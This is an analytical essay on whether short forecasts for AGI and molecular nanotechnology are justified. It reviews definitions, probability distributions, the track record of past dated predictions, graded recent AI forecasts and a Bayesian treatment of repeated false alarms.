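# Can Short Timelines for General-Purpose AI and Molecular Nanotechnology Be Justified?

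## What is being forecast, and what makes a timeline short or uncertain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is manufacturing by programmable, molecule-sized machines that mechanically position other molecules to build complex, atomically precise products cheaply and in bulk. Since the 1980s, many of the same people have forecast both, often for a date ten or twenty years off, without an agreed model of how engineers would achieve either. To judge these forecasts, it helps to know what would count as achieving each technology and what kind of claim such a forecast makes.

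### Artificial general intelligence

People have used the term AGI for quite different machines. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces it to a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when the field was struggling. He distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, which people now often conflate when they use the term. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate, and because of that generality two well-known researchers announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Many others now use the term to mean something closer to superhuman intelligence.

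A forecast therefore needs a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight families of thresholds. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work" but does not specify what "most" means or which tasks qualify. The definition in the first paragraph is equally vague but covers only cognitive work, so a machine could meet it without being able to do physical work such as plumbing. To meet a stricter standard, which forecasters call TED-AI (for "top human-expert dominating"), a system must equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must change the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or the Industrial Revolution did. Some thresholds are much narrower than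 AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Some forecasts also limit what the AI may cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance of AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and explicitly excludes a superhuman but expensive AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, compares several current forecasts on the same point. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so it is hard to see how anyone will judge the prediction right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth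 of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050, conditional on such AI arriving before 2100.

A timeline also depends on which stage the forecaster is dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is widely used; and productivity or employment visibly changes. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across whole sectors. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gap may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI to first exist by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

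On the evidence so far, AGI in the sense used here remains something to forecast. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. OpenAI's own results for the model are uneven, with 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The model did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed and predictable puzzles leave out most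 of the messiness of the real world. Nobody has converted scores like these into a share of the economy's cognitive work.

The vagueness is awkward, but it probably doesn't make forecasts useless. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for walking through the cloud, even though they may disagree, once inside, about when they entered it.

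### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology (MNT) widely known with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). His scheme centres on the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build structures, including copies of itself. In its basic operation, called mechanosynthesis, the machine brings a molecular tool holding a reactive fragment to a chosen site on the workpiece, a chemical bond forms there, and the tool withdraws for the next fragment. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by random motion in a liquid or gas, and the chemist has to choose conditions under which the right ones react, whereas in mechanosynthesis the machine controls which molecules react by positioning them.

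A single assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could see, so assemblers would need to copy themselves. If every assembler makes one copy of itself per round, sixty rounds turn one assembler into about a billion billion. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*, a short essay for lay readers, describes the hoped-for result as fleets of assemblers that build a car or a spacecraft from cheap feedstock without human help. The essay argues that this should be taken seriously because whales grow from microscopic beginnings in a roughly similar way. The comparison is partly fair, since cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes that join amino acids into proteins according to a program. But a ribosome makes only one class of product, and a whale grows slowly and is not made to order. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued until his death that the chemistry of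 bonding would make general assemblers impossible. Drexler's technical case needs its own section.

Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is something else. Edge's list includes sunscreen, motor oil, lipstick and ski wax, all with very small particles in them. Chemists make such particles and coatings in bulk, with no control over where a given atom ends up. Computer chips have features only nanometres wide, but manufacturers pattern them over a whole wafer with light, deposition and etching, and no machine picks up a molecule and puts it somewhere. Growth in these industries is therefore poor evidence about MNT, although some of their instruments may be useful to it. (Many authors now say "atomically precise manufacturing", or APM, partly to escape the muddle.)

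Forecasts of MNT also depend on which achievement counts. Making one chosen bond with the tip of a microscope is mechanosynthesis. A device that repeats the operation thousands of times without supervision would be a much greater achievement, and a factory that makes complicated goods by the kilogram, at a price people will pay, would be greater still. Only the factory is MNT as defined here, so someone who has the microscope tip in mind will give an earlier date.

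### Why discuss them together

General-purpose AI and molecular nanotechnology are alike mainly in how people argue that they will arrive soon. Both would be general-purpose, so forecasters expect very large effects and are tempted to treat the date as the only open question. Neither has a precedent. Forecasters can also appeal to a feedback loop in which each technology helps produce more or better versions of itself. AI that does AI research would speed up the development of better AI. Sarma and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement and set the threshold of concern at the automation of all or nearly all AI research. Molecular assemblers could make more assemblers, as well as better tools for building the next design.

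These loops differ because copying only produces more machines of the same kind, and someone still has to design a better one, whereas an AI that does research would do the design work itself. But a forecaster can use either loop to dismiss a record of slow progress, by arguing that progress will be slow only until the loop starts.

The same writers also often forecast both technologies. Drexler's 1986 book has a chapter on thinking machines, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for both in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Comparing the two is useful today because AI now has an enormous industry and a stream of measurements, while MNT has a few laboratories. The contrast gives some idea of how much of a short timeline rests on measured progress and how much on the appeal of the argument.

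### A timeline is a spread of dates

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date a technology arrives. A forecast of "AGI in 2032" is incomplete because 2032 could be the most likely year, the median, or the latest date the speaker can imagine.

Take an invented forecaster who makes up her mind about some technology in January 2027. She thinks it could come quite soon if the present approach works, and very much later if it does not. Her distribution climbs quickly, peaks early and then trails off over decades, a shape that statisticians call right-skewed. (The numbers below come from a lognormal curve with a median of fifteen years and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.)

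| By the end of | Chance that the technology has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% |
| 2032 | 18% |
| 2036 | 34% |
| 2041 | 50% |
| 2051 | 70% |
| 2080 | 90% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2032, but she gives that year only about a 4% chance. She thinks it 82% likely that the technology will not have arrived by the end of 2032. Her median, the date by which the technology is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2041. Her 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the distribution, runs from early 2031 to the end of 2080. A newspaper could accurately report either that she thinks 2032 is the most likely year or that she doubts the technology will arrive within ten years.

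*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might come about, but Ord says many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord also gives the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028 but had only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him and his co-forecasters in November 2026 as giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

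### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak short-timeline claim is that a technology has at least a 10% probability of arriving within ten years, which means that the forecast's 80% interval begins within that period. The strong short-timeline claim is that the technology is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, which means that the median falls within that period. The invented forecaster, who puts the probability at 34%, accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one.

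So does Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038 and who gives it about a one in five chance of coming within five years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, goes well beyond the strong claim. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that he had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reject even the weak claim for their very demanding threshold, which they give a less than 1% chance of being met by 2043.

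Much of the disagreement over timelines comes from confusing these claims. Ord thinks many of the disputants are describing different aspects of the same situation. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, which is alarming if it has even a modest chance of being true. Another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. On Ord's distribution, both are right. The reply would count against a strong claim that AI will probably transform the world within a few years, but not against the weak claim that it could.

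The two claims therefore carry different burdens of proof. To deny the weak claim, a sceptic has to be more than 90% sure that the technology will not arrive within the decade, which is itself a confident forecast. But a probability of 10% also needs justification. Many conceivable machines break no known law of physics, and it would be unreasonable to give each of them a 10% chance of appearing by 2036. How high a probability has to be before anyone should act on it is a separate question (Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year). Both claims apply to both technologies, so there are four verdicts to reach, and they need not be the same.

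### When the uncertainty is deep

A distribution can be wide without deep uncertainty. Suppose an engineer knows that a river has a 2% chance of flooding in any given year. Her 80% interval for the next flood runs from about 5 years to about 114, yet she understands the situation well and has a model that other engineers accept.

Uncertainty is deep when that agreement is missing. The DMDU Society, an association of people who study decisions of this kind, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences or the probabilities to put into it. Both the society and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* add disagreement over how to value the outcomes, though that bears more on policy than on dates. AGI fits the description. Sarma and colleagues remark that people with similar training, in the same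 organisations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions about it. The forecasts are also unstable. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that the community estimate for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It concludes that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off. This is correct, but not knowing is also different from knowing that it is near.

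Forecasters can take an inside view or an outside view. The inside view works from the details of the case, such as how quickly AI systems are improving at long tasks, or which steps lie between a microscope tip and a molecular factory. The outside view looks instead at how similar cases turned out. These cases make up a reference class, and the frequency of success among them is the base rate. It is hard to decide which cases are similar. Forecasters could group AGI with earlier predictions of AGI, with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, or with ambitious products that a rich industry has promised its investors, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate from all of them.

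A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurs. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Metaculus has a good record on well-specified, short-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee good calibration on an unprecedented event. Seeing whether AGI arrives by a given date would not settle much either. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, a forecast that gave it a 99% chance by then will be hard to defend, but a forecast of 30% could still have been reasonable.

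## How have dated forecasts of the two technologies turned out?

Forecasters have put dates on human-level machine intelligence since the 1950s and on the molecular assembler since the 1980s. Many of those dates have passed, and neither technology has arrived. The forecasts can still be hard to judge, because many of the famous ones were vague or have been repeated without their context. More recently, forecasters have also predicted nearer, more measurable results, such as the best AI score on a test at the end of the year, and have often underestimated them.

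### AI forecasts that came due too early

For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early forecasts and read them in context. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. He also found that people who quote these forecasts today often exaggerate them. The table lists some of the better-known early and later forecasts whose dates have passed.

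| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | A machine designs far better machines, and science explodes | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Did not happen |
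| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far surpasses any person at all intellectual work | 1984–2004 | Did not happen |
| Doug Lenat | 2005 | A "singularity" | 2015 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human | 2025 | Graded "mostly false" |

Simon's 1960 forecast is the most quoted, usually as a prediction of AGI by 1980. But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like human-level AI. The passage may be weaker evidence for that reading than Muehlhauser suggests, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people could keep it in some jobs even if machines were better at every job. On either reading, the machines of 1980 fell far short of the forecast.

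In 1970 *Life* magazine also quoted Minsky making a much bolder forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". The article is unreliable in other ways. It gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and it says the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. The 1970 forecast probably shouldn't count against Minsky, but his 1967 forecast should.

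Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was more careful and revised his dates in print. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

Many of their colleagues expected a longer wait. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% twenty to fifty years, and 42% more than fifty. The fifty years ended in 2022 without such a computer, so the first two groups, together a majority, were wrong, while the third may still be right.

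According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later described its goal as building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast is very unlikely to be wrong.

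Moravec returned to firmer dates in *Mind Children* (1988), where he estimated that a supercomputer would match the computing power of the human brain by 2010, and a personal computer by 2030. His forecast of supercomputer processing power was good, since supercomputers passed the speed he had named well before 2010. But it failed as a guide to when machines would think, because none of those supercomputers had anything like human intelligence.

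An April 2005 commentary by Mike Treder for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes Lenat, the head of Cycorp, as saying that the world was heading towards a singularity and would see it in less than ten years. (The word usually means the point at which machines smarter than humans start to transform the world.) Lenat was extrapolating from his own program, Cyc, which held about three million statements of common-sense knowledge. He thought it was close to having enough to collect the rest for itself, and he planned to put it on the web that year so that the public could teach it.

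People have kept making forecasts of this kind. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Musk's and one from the programmer Victor Taelin. Taelin was willing to bet up to 100,000 dollars that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. That did not happen. Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, and none did. McLau's miss is less embarrassing than Taelin's, because a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about four in ten forecasts made at 60%.

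### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looks beyond famous examples to 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected them from the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, and Armstrong had to reduce each to a single "median" date. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% probability if there was one. For a group of experts he used the median member's date, so a whole survey could become one data point. Some forecasters gave dates only for a somewhat weaker or a much stronger machine, and he used those dates without correction. He judged phrases such as "during this century" case by case.

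This procedure is reasonable, but it can create differences the forecasters did not intend. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that later cleaned up and re-analysed the same data, points out that someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but a midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a forecaster claimed AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which the forecaster claimed it was less likely than not. The median was 2037 on the first measure and 2033 on the second, compared with 2030 on Armstrong's.

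Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions were spread over the whole range and often differed by fifty years. But many gave a date 16 to 25 years after they were made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions the study classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. From this they concluded that experts were doing no better than anyone else, and that current predictions looked just like past failures.

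The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise, only one for how the forecaster had arrived at the date. One of that column's eight possible entries was "expert authority", and exactly 62 predictions carried that label. The "non-experts" therefore included both real non-experts and experts who had used a model or given an argument, and some people, among them Moravec, Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said the error came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He argued that the broader conclusion still held because the experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists would expect people to be bad at a task in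 which they get no feedback.

When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by what they worked on, the groups differed. The table combines AI Impacts' median dates with a recount that Armstrong gave Grace.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
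| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers did. But the sample since 2000 is small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups.

Some clustering remains after the recount. Armstrong thought that every group except the last still tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years off. But that fifteen-year band holds 36% of the recounted predictions, the same share as a ten-year band held in the original figures, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same entries. AI Impacts also puts the median wait at 30 years, so "AI is always twenty years away" describes a common answer, but not the one most forecasters gave. Predicted waits did not shrink over the decades, and the correlation between the year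 of a prediction and its wait was only 0.13. The six earliest predictions were unusually hopeful. All had waits below the median, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the idea. If the law were true, older forecasters would also predict shorter waits, but the later analysis by AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). The spreadsheet error doesn't affect this test, which didn't involve expertise.

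The collection is also an unusual sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in a graph he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People may also be more likely to volunteer a date in public if it is exciting. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half the surveys gave dates roughly ten years later, while the rest roughly agreed. For instance, the AI researchers Kruel questioned gave a median date of 2062, while the median for comparable public statements was 2051.

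### Dates for the molecular assembler

Nobody seems to have collected forecasts of molecular nanotechnology on the same scale. The record is mainly a few dates from people close to the subject. The most useful come from a poll *Wired* published in 1995, in which five researchers each predicted the year the molecular assembler would arrive.

| Researcher | Forecast | Years ahead in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
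| Richard Smalley | 2000 | 5 |
| Robert Birge | 2005 | 10 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2010 | 15 |
| Eric Drexler | 2015 | 20 |
| Donald Brenner | 2025 | 30 |
| Mean | 2011 | 16 |

All five dates have passed, including Brenner's, which allowed three decades, and nobody has built an assembler. Smalley's forecast is the oddest, because he gave the earliest date but later became the leading sceptic. He may have been thinking of a much simpler device in 1995, or he may have changed his mind after looking at the chemistry more closely. Although Drexler was the great advocate of assemblers, he was more cautious about the date than three of the other four forecasters.

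Drexler's own dates are fewer and vaguer than his reputation suggests. People commonly summarise his 1986 book as forecasting assemblers in about thirty years, which would have meant 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) says that in his books of 1986 and 1992 he expected all of it to happen "in a few decades", a forecast that is hard to assess because only three decades have passed and "a few" could mean five. Together with his answer to *Wired*, these accounts suggest that his expected date hardly moved between 1986 and 1995. Unlike Good, he did not keep pushing the date back, but it passed without an assembler.

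By then most chemists and physicists had lost interest in the assembler. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler told about 300 people at a conference of his Foresight Institute in November 1998 that there was no real controversy about nanotechnology and that nobody had given him a technical criticism that stood up. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that, if anything, enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas was falling as real expertise in making very small things grew. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and institute director, still thought that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms were the most likely way forward. Zyvex, a start-up, intended to build one.

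Treder's 2005 commentary contains the firmest forecast of molecular nanotechnology. He wrote for a small group that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing, and he said the group had no expertise in AI. "But we are experts on advanced nanotechnology," he wrote, and they felt safe in stating that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. He added that the more they learned about progress in the supporting technologies, the clearer it became that there was not much time. If "likely" means more likely than not, this was a strong short-timeline claim, and the ten years ended in April 2015. The technology blogger Brian Wang gave a range of 2015 to 2023, which has also passed.

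These forecasts missed by more than a few years, since no laboratory was close to building a molecular factory by the predicted dates. Some defenders say the work never received the funding Drexler had assumed, while critics say he underestimated how hard the science was. Either would explain the delay.

### Forecasts that expected too little

In recent years, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on shorter-term, more definite questions. When Open Philanthropy checked for bias in a Metaculus tournament that offered prize money for accuracy, it found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. If AI forecasters had simply been too hopeful all along, they should have overestimated progress on these questions too.

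An earlier set of expert forecasts was too pessimistic about some AI milestones and too optimistic about others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the forecast dates for many milestones with the dates AI reached them. AI reached the milestone of writing Python code for standard algorithms such as quicksort in 2021, five years before the forecast date of 2026. Folding laundry as well as the best humans was forecast for mid-2021, but the article lists it as not yet achieved.

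The best recent record covers only one year, 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
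| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

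Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The accurate forecasts are a little less impressive than they look, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was new, and o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to nearly 72%. Still, forecasters could not have arrived at these numbers if they had assumed that AI always falls short of expectations.

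The one overestimate may be partly due to faulty problems in SWE-bench. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59% of them, or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. With that many faulty problems, a score of 88% would have been very hard to reach honestly. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but it based that on an estimated error rate of only 5–10%.

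The forecasters did worst on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Its $4.7 billion used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Public worry, however, grew much less than they expected.

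The AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected such machines later were slightly better at forecasting the next year's benchmark results than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

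Panels with more formal credentials have made similar errors. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with dangerous biology. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This finding is about benchmarks, and the panel's date for AGI itself, 2050, will not be tested for decades.

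### Two scenarios graded

A scenario is harder to grade than a benchmark forecast because it mixes numbers with a story. In 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
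| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 were right and seven were wrong. This is impressive because the predictions predate ChatGPT, but the count rests on one reader's judgement of what counts as correct. The share of wholly correct predictions fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that this timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the scenario can fairly be treated as roughly what Kokotajlo expected at that time.

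In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction in the AI 2027 scenario, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the forecast, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario places two years after its start would take about three years.

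The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 separate predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average over all the predictions gives a higher pace, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average over categories so that computing power would not dominate. They also regarded most of the non-numerical predictions as on pace, including the prediction that early AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

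The scenario's individual forecasts varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion forecast, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI was speeding up the companies' own research less than the scenario had supposed, and most of that gap arose because the authors had come to think their estimate for early 2025 was too high.

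Their grade for time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete, depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. Measured by tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their April 2025 model. It was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they actually published with the scenario, but that curve contained an error.

If the 65% pace continued, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also said their timelines had lengthened during 2025, though Kokotajlo's later shortened again.

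### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

People who think that experts are too dismissive of new technology often cite examples much older than AI. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whose own early forecasts of it gave dates that were too early, both rely on the same few stories. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the harnessing of atomic energy "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing the first reactor. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, two years before they flew.

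Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), agrees that confident dismissals deserve little trust but thinks the stories support this less well than their tellers imply. Much of his case comes from Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, and historians disagree about whether the idea came the next day. One suggestion is that Rutherford was deliberately hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. When asked what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said "ten percent", and a single event with a 10% chance happening does not show that he was a bad forecaster. The only evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous. He may have misremembered or embellished the remark, or he may have made it on a bad day.

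One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* makes a good argument that the link between Rutherford and Szilard strengthens the case for unpredictability, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would provoke the discovery. Another says it doesn't much matter whether Fermi privately meant 10% if everyone who heard "remote" took it to mean practically never. This seems right about listeners who have only the words to go on, although Fermi gave the number after a single question.

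Aird's more damaging objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky were probably looking for failures, or remembered these stories because they were failures. Anyone who searches the whole history of technology will find four expert blunders whether experts are usually wrong or almost always right, so finding four is only weak evidence about how often experts are wrong. He suspects that the same examples keep coming up partly because writers copy one another, and perhaps also because clearer examples are hard to find.

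Kokotajlo answered that even hand-picked cases can be informative if the pool is small. If there have been only a hundred important inventions, and the aeroplane and the nuclear bomb are two of them, then at least 2% of important inventions took almost everyone by surprise. Aird thought this a good point. It gives a minimum for how often a major technology arrives before nearly anyone expects it, but no figure for how often one arrives decades later than experts predicted or, like the assembler, has yet to arrive.

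## How much should past errors change a forecast made today?

Every forecast that AGI or the assembler would arrive by a date now past has been wrong. Many people conclude from this that current forecasts are wrong too, but that doesn't follow, because someone who has been wrong ten times may be right the eleventh. Still, if people announce in every decade that AGI is near, whatever the state of the field, their latest announcement is only weak evidence that it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to estimate how weak.

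### What a false alarm is worth

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years before she hears anyone's forecast. Prominent researchers then warn that it is close. Based on the record, she thinks they would do so 95% of the time if AGI were that close and 90% of the time if it weren't. Out of 100 such situations, AGI is close in 20, and she hears the warning in 19 of them. In the other 80 it isn't close, and she hears the warning in 72. So she hears the warning in 91 situations, and AGI is close in 19 of those, or about 21%.

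The alarm has moved her by one percentage point. It would have moved her much further if researchers rarely raised it by mistake.

| Alarm if AGI is close | Alarm if AGI is not close | Her probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% |

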